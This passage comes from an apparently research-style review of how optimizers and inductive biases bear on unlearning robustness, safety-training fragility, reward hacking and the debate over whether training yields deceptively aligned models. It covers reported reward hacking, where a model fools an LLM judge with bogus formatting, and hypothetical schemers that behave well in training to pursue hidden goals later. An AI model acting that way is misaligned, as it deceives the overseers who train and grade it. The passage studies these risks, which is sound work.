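$$\hat g = \frac{L(\theta+\mu u) - L(\theta-\mu u)}{2\mu}\,u$$

On average, this estimate follows the gradient of a smoothed loss, which is the average of $L$ over small random changes to the parameters. For small $\mu$, the smoothed loss is approximately $L$ plus a multiple of the Hessian trace, so the method is inherently biased toward flat solutions.

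Before quantization or retraining, the zeroth-order models retained more of the text meant to be removed than the other models did, and they had lost more of their useful knowledge. But after quantization to 4 bits, or 100 steps of retraining on that text, they retained the least of it. The models trained with Sophia were the least robust to quantization. The sign-based methods were more robust than Adam to quantization, but only occasionally to retraining.

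Lang and colleagues also interpolated linearly between the weights of pairs of unlearned models and tested the resulting models. Performance stayed steady between Adam and the sign-based methods but not between Adam and the zeroth-order method, which suggests that Adam and the zeroth-order method had reached separate low-loss regions.

The zeroth-order models may have recalled less partly because they were worse in general. A hybrid that alternates Adam with zeroth-order steps provides some evidence against this explanation. On the book-removal task, the model trained with the hybrid forgot more than the Adam-trained model before any tampering, kept its useful knowledge, and better resisted quantization and retraining. So the optimizer can affect a model's weights, its outputs and its behavior after tampering. These experiments don't measure goals, but the result matters to a developer who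 wants to remove a harmful ability.

### Safety training and resistance to damage

In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to refusals. Quantizing both the weights and the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 4 bits raised its rate of harmful answers on one test from 10.7% to 25.7%. They gave the model 100 steps of ordinary safety training, then compared 10 more ordinary steps with 10 zeroth-order steps. Averaged over three measures, the zeroth-order version gave fewer harmful answers under every kind of damage they tried.

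The effect was small and uneven. With 4-bit weights, adding the zeroth-order steps to the 100-step model reduced the rate on one measure from 9.0% to 6.7%. The reported rates are consistent with 300 test prompts, which would make this a difference of about seven answers. Nothing changed under strong weight noise, and one of the three measures got slightly worse with 4-bit weights and activations.

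Which optimizer gives the model more robust to damage also depends on the amount of pretraining data. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) compared models of up to 600 million weights after adding noise to them. The Muon models generally had the lower loss under noise when there was little pretraining data, and the AdamW models did when there was more. The optimizer that gives the more robust small model may therefore not do so at full scale.

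### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is a different failure, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting flaws in how its work is graded. A search found no study that compares how different optimizers affect it. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), for example, uses the same optimizer settings throughout. The closest experiments modify the gradient before the optimizer uses it. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) delayed the hacking by restricting updates to directions taken from a clean run.

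Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead penalized large gradients, which pushes training toward flat regions. They reasoned that a flaw in the grading often produces a narrow peak of undeserved reward. They trained Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems, with another language model as the judge. Without a penalty, the 0.5-billion-weight model learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. The table gives the true accuracy after training.

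| Penalty | 0.5 billion weights | 1.5 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| None | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL divergence from the original model | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient size | 41.0% | 67.8% |

In these experiments, a preference for flatness changed what the models learned to do. But the researchers built that preference into the training objective, so the table doesn't show how Adam and Muon would differ without it. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that a flaw in the grading could produce a broad, flat region of undeserved reward, and their penalty could then make reward hacking worse.

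## Arguments that training favours deceptive or honest models

The misaligned models in the experiments above give themselves away as soon as someone asks the right questions. A deceptive model would behave well for as long as it expected training to correct it, so the case for expecting such models has rested mainly on arguments about inductive bias. The simplicity argument has four premises:

1. Several kinds of model, some honest and some deceptive, do equally well in training.
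2. Among models that do equally well, training favors the simpler ones, by some measure of simplicity.
3. Deceptive models are simpler by that measure, because they can have simpler goals.
4. The preference is strong enough to decide which kind of model training produces.

If all four premises are true, training will usually produce a deceptive model. Anyone who thinks honest models are simpler can reverse the third premise and use the same argument to conclude that training will usually produce an honest one.

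### Hubinger's three kinds of model

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, assumes that training eventually becomes so varied that a model can do well only if it fully understands what its developers want. In CoinRun, for example, the developers would keep moving the coin until "go right" stopped working. Three kinds of model could pass such training:

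- An internally aligned model has the intended goal built in.
- A corrigibly aligned model has the goal of finding out what its developers want and doing it. It contains a pointer, which tells it where in its knowledge of the world to look for the answer.
- A deceptively aligned model has some other long-term goal, and does well in training so that it can pursue that goal later.

Hubinger borrows an analogy from the researcher Buck Shlegeris about three people who follow the Bible perfectly. Jesus does so because he shares God's values, Martin Luther because he wants to do whatever the Bible says, and Blaise Pascal because he is afraid of going to hell. The first two represent honest models, and Pascal represents a deceptive one.

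Whether training produces a deceptive or an honest model may depend on how much the course of a run affects the result. Path dependence is high when similar runs can produce very different models, and low when nearly all of them produce the same one. Hubinger found evidence for both. Copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on the same data, sometimes generalized in completely different ways, but networks trained for long enough on arithmetic problems can settle on the exact algorithm regardless of what they were doing before. Hubinger thought low path dependence slightly more likely, but expected deceptive models by default in either case.

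### If the path matters

Early in training, a model relies on proxies, which are rough stand-ins for the intended goal, such as moving right in CoinRun. It is also learning about the world, and at some point that includes how its own training works. Hubinger describes one plausible path to each kind of model:

1. Training perfects the proxies before the model understands the training process. The model is then internally aligned, and becoming deceptive wouldn't improve its performance.
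2. The model comes to understand training while its proxies are still flawed, so it knows more about what its developers want than its behavior reflects. Training closes this gap by replacing the proxies with a pointer, and the model becomes corrigibly aligned.
3. The same gap appears, but training closes it by stretching the proxies into long-term goals. The model now has a reason to use everything it knows about what its developers want, because good performance protects its chance to pursue those goals later.

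Hubinger thinks the first path is unlikely because each improvement to a proxy brings less benefit than the last, and on hard tasks most of the early gains come from learning about the world. The second path requires many corrections, because a pointer can be slightly wrong in many ways. A duckling, for example, identifies its mother as the first thing it sees, and this simple pointer fails if it sees a person first. The third path needs only one short change, which immediately gives the best performance that the model's knowledge allows. After that, the gradient does not push the model towards a different goal, since every long-term goal leads to the same behavior in training.

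The third path is harder than it sounds because gradient descent works in small steps, and it will extend a goal's time horizon only if each step lowers the loss. A slightly longer horizon may bring no benefit until it is long enough to give the model a reason to care about surviving training. Hubinger also makes an exception for simple training objectives, such as predicting text, which training may be able to instil directly. He therefore guesses that pretraining alone won't produce deceptive models, but he is more worried about later training on human approval.

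### If only the final model matters

Under low path dependence, Hubinger compares the finished models by simplicity and speed. Simplicity means the length of the code needed to write the algorithm that the weights implement. Hubinger divides that code into knowledge of the world, a procedure for planning, and a goal. All three kinds of model need roughly the same knowledge and planning, so they differ mainly in the goal. An internally aligned model has to contain the whole intended goal, and a corrigibly aligned model has to contain an accurate pointer to it. A deceptive model needs only the simplest long-term goal available, such as making paperclips. As developers ask for more complicated things, the code for the intended goal and for the pointer gets longer, while the code for the deceptive model's goal stays the same length.

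The deceptive model needs less code but more computation each time it runs, because its weights don't store instructions for how to behave in training. It has to work this out from its goal and its knowledge. A bias towards fast algorithms would therefore favour honest models.

Hubinger doubts that developers could rely on a preference for fast algorithms, because it seems to harm performance. In one experiment with translation models of different sizes, the smallest models that fitted the training data perfectly had the worst test loss. This evidence is indirect, because the number of weights is only a rough measure of how much computation an algorithm needs. Speed also acts more as a limit than as a preference in ordinary training, because a network has a fixed number of layers and an algorithm that fits within them is not penalised further for being slow.

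### How much a simpler goal saves

In *Simplicity arguments*, part of a longer report on scheming, Joe Carlsmith (2023) asks what "simpler" means and how large the difference is. Hubinger measures simplicity by code length, which depends on the programming language, so Carlsmith often counts the parameters a network uses to encode its algorithm instead. Some people also call a hypothesis simple just because it has a high prior probability. The second premise is then true by definition, but we would need separate evidence that deceptive models are simple in that sense.

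Carlsmith distinguishes two reasons why training might favor models that use fewer parameters. The first is that simplicity may be a "contributor to reward", because a model that uses fewer parameters for its goal has more left for everything else and so performs better. The second is that simplicity may be an "extra criterion", which favors some models over others even when they perform equally well. This would happen if simple functions took up more of the space of random starting weights. Carlsmith finds the first reason more compelling and hasn't investigated the second in depth.

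A deceptive model saves only a small share of its parameters. If a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 ideas as complicated as honesty, each idea takes at most about a million parameters, or a millionth of the model. The actual saving is even smaller, because a deceptive model must understand what its developers want in order to imitate an honest one. An honest model can reuse the same understanding by pointing to it, so it needs extra parameters only for the pointer.

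To estimate the size of a pointer to the intended goal, Carlsmith imagines a model with $2^{50}$ concepts. Fifty bits are enough to give each concept its own address. If the intended goal has an address of average length, an honest model needs at most about 50 bits more than a deceptive one. At one parameter per bit, that is 50 parameters in a model with a trillion. The deceptive model may also need extra parameters to reason about training and decide when to stop cooperating, which could offset this difference.

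The significance of a 50-bit difference depends on which of Carlsmith's two reasons applies. Its contribution to reward is negligible. If doubling the size of a trillion-parameter model lowered its loss by 0.01 per token, 50 spare parameters would lower it by about $5\times10^{-13}$ per token. The losses of two runs with different random seeds would normally differ by far more.

If training favours simplicity as an extra criterion, separate from performance, the same 50 bits could be decisive. If every additional bit halves a model's probability, 50 bits make it $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, times less likely, so the share of the model's capacity they take up is the wrong measure of their effect. Carlsmith's doubts about the size of the effect are therefore persuasive only if simplicity matters mainly through performance.

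The simplicity argument also has an implication that Carlsmith finds implausible. If training strongly favors simple goals and the path training takes doesn't matter, a deceptive model should have the simplest possible long-term goal. That might be to maximize hydrogen, even if training focused on gold coins. Someone could reply that goals prominent in training are easier to point to, but the intended goal is also prominent, so an honest model would get the same advantage.

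### Counting goals and counting functions

A related argument is based on the number of possible models rather than their simplicity. An honest model needs a fairly specific goal, while a deceptive model can have almost any long-term goal. More deceptive models than honest ones therefore do well in training, so training will probably produce a deceptive one. Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and is unsure how to justify its last step, since training doesn't select models at random. Carlsmith gives more weight to a weaker, "hazy" version: there seem to be many ways to end up with a deceptive model, so we should take the possibility seriously unless someone explains why training would avoid it.

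Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks always memorize their training data. A network that generalizes has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that memorizes can do anything on new inputs, so memorizers should be far more common. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so about $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ functions get all 992 training problems right. Almost none of these functions get even half of the other problems right, yet the network generalized.

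Belrose and Pope also rule out the explanation that networks can't represent the bad functions. Other researchers have trained networks to fit the training data while doing no better than chance on new data. These networks often lie close in weight space to the good ones that SGD finds.

They conclude that the error lies in the principle of indifference, the rule that we should consider all possibilities equally likely unless we have a reason not to. Its answers depend on how we divide up the possibilities. A 2026 post, *counting arguments in ai safety*, makes this point with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random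 inside the circle. Similarly, the share of possible goals that lead to deception depends on how we describe the space of goals.

One reader of that post replied that goals friendly to humans would take up a tiny share under almost any description. The post's author answered that nearly all DNA sequences for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it no legs. Evolution still regularly produces animals with legs, because it doesn't sample sequences at random.

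Belrose and Pope also question whether there are goals to count. Hubinger's version assumes that a model has a general planner that training can give any goal. Belrose and Pope think that training builds a collection of habits, each triggered by particular situations, and that a "goal" is our summary of the resulting behavior. They argue that a planner that could serve any goal would be wasteful in a network trained for particular tasks. Carlsmith replied that people do act on explicit goals, such as when they buy a plane ticket because they want to go to New York. If training on long tasks produces models that plan in the same way, it is reasonable to ask which goals they have.

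Belrose and Pope put the probability that future AI systems will spontaneously become schemers at perhaps 0.1% or less. Besides rejecting the counting argument, they give two direct reasons to expect honest models:

- Deep networks behave much like collections of shallower ones, which would have trouble with the chains of reasoning that scheming requires.
- Networks favor functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, but a schemer has to change its behavior completely when it notices subtle signs that it could get away with it.

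These reasons are more useful than the comparison with memorizing because they rely on specific biases that researchers could test, but neither is strong enough to justify a figure as low as 0.1%. A model that writes out its reasoning can build long chains of thought across many tokens, even if each pass through the network is shallow. Honest models, too, have to react sharply to small changes in their inputs, such as the word "not" in an instruction.

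### The replies

In the comments under Belrose and Pope's essay, Hubinger objected that they had counted functions when they should have counted the programs, or the settings of the weights, that implement those functions. Suppose a program has 1,000 bits. If a general rule takes up 100 of them, the other 900 can be anything, so $2^{900}$ programs implement the rule. If a table of the training answers takes up 300 bits, only $2^{700}$ programs contain it, whether the other 700 bits determine what the program does on new inputs or do nothing. The programs with the table compute many more functions, but $2^{200}$ times as many programs implement the rule.

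This answers the comparison with memorizing, but it also changes the argument for deception. Suppose every model has the same knowledge and planner. An honest model needs $h$ more bits to specify the intended goal. A deceptive model needs $s$ more bits for a long time horizon and for reasoning about training, and the bits that specify its goal can take any value. The ratio of deceptive programs to honest ones is then

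$$\frac{N_{\text{deceptive}}}{N_{\text{honest}}} = 2^{\,h-s}$$

The number of possible goals doesn't appear in the formula. With $h=50$, there are a billion deceptive programs for every honest one if $s=20$, and a thousand honest programs for every deceptive one if $s=60$. If only one goal in a thousand would motivate a model to scheme, the effect is the same as adding 10 bits to $s$. So the corrected counting argument depends on the third premise of the simplicity argument. Carlsmith's example suggests that $h$ could be 50 or less, but neither side estimates $s$.

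The essay's defenders replied to Hubinger by questioning whether reasoning about programs on an idealized computer applies to neural networks at all. Hubinger agreed that theoretical arguments about inductive bias are shaky, and pointed to experiments in which his team had trained language models to reason deceptively. Further safety training removed this reasoning from small models but not from large ones. Critics answered that the team had trained the deception in directly. The experiments therefore show that deception can persist once a model has it, but not that ordinary training would produce it.

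Carlsmith defended the hazy version with another analogy, in which a town has a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If all we know about Bob is that he ate out on Saturday, a good guess is that he ate Chinese food. If we then learn that he went golfing last week, although the town has many more cinemas than golf courses, our guess shouldn't change much. Similarly, networks' failure to memorize shows that training favors some models over others, but not that it favors honest ones. To show that, Belrose and Pope would have to name a property that training avoids and that schemers share with memorizers. An obvious candidate is complexity, which leads back to the question of whether deceptive models are simpler.

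Belrose and Pope argue against that step with a second parallel. They say a network that memorizes could give the same output for every new input, which is a very simple rule, so a preference for simplicity should also lead to memorizing. Carlsmith replies convincingly that fitting the training data and then switching to a completely different function elsewhere isn't simple. In the addition example, such a network would have to store 992 answers, which takes far more space than the rule for adding. Carlsmith also accepts that good evidence about SGD's actual biases would matter much more than any counting argument.

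### What the optimizer can change

Both sides of this debate mostly discuss SGD or gradient descent in general, although developers train large language models with AdamW or Muon. The choice of optimizer matters little to the first premise, because the data, the loss and the architecture determine which weight settings fit. The optimizer affects only how close a training run of limited length gets to those settings.

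The first premise requires the losses to be almost exactly equal, since even a tiny difference in fit can outweigh a large difference in complexity. A deceptive model might do slightly worse if its extra reasoning takes up capacity or occasionally fails, and so might an honest model if its pointer is slightly inaccurate. The latter possibility is part of Hubinger's case for expecting deception.

The optimizer can affect the other three premises. It may change which measure of simplicity matters and how strongly training favors simple models. If path dependence is high, it may also change the path training takes. Idealized versions of three optimizers show how much more would have to be shown before each argument favored either deceptive or honest models.

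### An optimizer that samples like a Bayesian

If an optimizer reaches each kind of model in proportion to its posterior probability, the path training takes doesn't matter, and switching to another such optimizer doesn't change the odds of getting each kind. At equal loss, those odds depend on the volume of weight settings that implement each kind.

To conclude that deceptive models are more likely, we have to assume that the machinery for scheming constrains the weights less than the intended goal does, so that $s$ is smaller than $h$ when we measure both by volume in weight space. Comparing code lengths doesn't guarantee this, as Lau and colleagues' lookup-table example showed. To conclude that honest models are more likely, we have to assume the opposite.

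Real optimizers only approximate Bayesian sampling. Hubinger describes developers as some number of bits "underwater", meaning how much extra selection they would need to make an honest model as likely as a deceptive one. The tenfold discrepancies that Mingard and colleagues observed equal about 3.3 bits, so they could reverse a gap of 2 bits but not one of 50. Hubinger considers the size of the gap unclear and mentions both 10 and 10,000 bits as possibilities.

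Hubinger cites Mingard and colleagues' work as evidence for low path dependence, but their method would count an honest and a deceptive model as the same function if the two behaved alike on ordinary inputs. SGD could therefore favor either one by any factor without changing the measured agreement with Bayesian sampling.

### An optimizer that ignores the parameterization

Ideal natural gradient descent (NGD) ignores the parameterization, so it treats two networks alike if they compute the same function, even if one uses fewer weights to store its goal. This makes arguments based on counting parameters or weight settings much weaker, although a model that saves capacity could still fit the data slightly better. The case for deceptive models is therefore weaker if $s$ is smaller than $h$, and the case for honest models is weaker if $s$ is larger.

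Natural gradient descent has its own biases, but they don't clearly favor honest or deceptive models. If it measures distance by predictions on the training inputs, an honest and a deceptive model that agree on all of those inputs are at zero distance from each other. The trained model's behavior on other inputs could then depend heavily on where training started, as it did in Kerekes and colleagues' matrix-completion experiment.

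An argument for either conclusion therefore needs an assumption about the starting model. NGD might preserve a pretrained model's existing tendencies, whether those are to do what people ask in unfamiliar situations or to pursue other aims when it thinks no one is watching. Real versions of NGD, which use damping and approximations, would fall somewhere between exact NGD and ordinary gradient descent.

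### An optimizer that learns all features at once

An idealized Muon would matter most under high path dependence, because Hubinger's paths depend on what the model learns first. The first path leads to an honest model if training corrects the goal before the model understands the training process. Suppose we treat the correction of the goal and the understanding of training as the two components, one of strength 4 and the other of strength 1, in the linear network discussed earlier. Gradient flow then finishes the stronger one first, and spectral descent, the simplified Muon, finishes the weaker one first:

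| Stronger signal | Gradient flow finishes first | Spectral descent finishes first |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of training | Understanding of training | Correction of the goal |
| Correction of the goal | Correction of the goal | Understanding of training |

If the signal for understanding training is stronger than the signal for correcting the goal, switching to spectral descent helps produce an honest model. If it is weaker, the switch opens the gap that can lead to deception. Hubinger expects knowledge of the world to bring most of the early gains, which fits the first case better. By that reasoning, Muon would make honest models somewhat more likely.

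This is a weak reason to prefer Muon. The linear network learns its components independently, but a model can't understand its own training until it has learned a lot about computers and machine learning. Both signals may also be weak, because few training examples distinguish a good proxy from the intended goal and few reward a model for knowing how its training works.

Learning features at equal rates could also affect whether a model develops a single overall goal. In the routing task, SGD found a solution that all the pairings shared, while simplified Muon stored each pairing separately. A schemer resembles the shared solution, because one long-term goal accounts for its good behavior in every situation. A model made of separate habits, as Belrose and Pope imagine, would be less likely to scheme, but also less likely to have a commitment to honesty that extends to new situations. Muon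 could therefore make both a consistent schemer and a consistently honest model less likely. This assumes that goals form the way shared directions do in a small linear network, which is a large leap.

### Why flatness and the LLC don't favor either side

If training favors flat or degenerate solutions, whether it favors deceptive or honest models may depend on which have the lower local learning coefficient (LLC). None of the measurements discussed so far compares a deceptive model with an honest one that performs equally well in training, and theory doesn't determine which would have the lower LLC.

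Suppose each kind of model stores its goal in 40 weights. In a deceptive model, small changes to those weights alter its later behaviour but not its behaviour in training, so the loss stays the same and the weights add nothing to the LLC. In an honest model, the goal directly affects the training outputs. If the data constrain all 40 weights in the ordinary way, each adds 1/2 to the LLC, for a total of 20. By this comparison, the deceptive model is more degenerate.

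However, the deceptive model also needs to reason correctly about training, or its performance suffers. If that takes another 60 constrained weights, it adds 30 to the LLC, and the deceptive model's total is higher by 10. If it takes only 20, the deceptive model's total is lower by 10. At equal loss and with a million examples, a difference of 10 would give a Bayesian learner odds of about $10^{60}$ to one in favor of the model with the lower LLC. Which model the learner favors could therefore depend on whether the reasoning takes 20 or 60 extra weights, and the actual number is unknown.

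Flatness has the same problem, and it also changes when we rescale the weights. The closest measurement is the noise test by Turner's team, but it compared two kinds of model that both misbehaved openly and had different training losses. A deceptive model would have to match an honest model's loss while hiding its goal.

Researchers also can't judge a model's honesty from the LLC of the whole network. The model's goal may contribute only a small part of the total, and other differences can easily hide that contribution. Even in Shirodkar's small network trained to add two numbers, the LLC of the feed-forward layers depended heavily on AdamW's settings.
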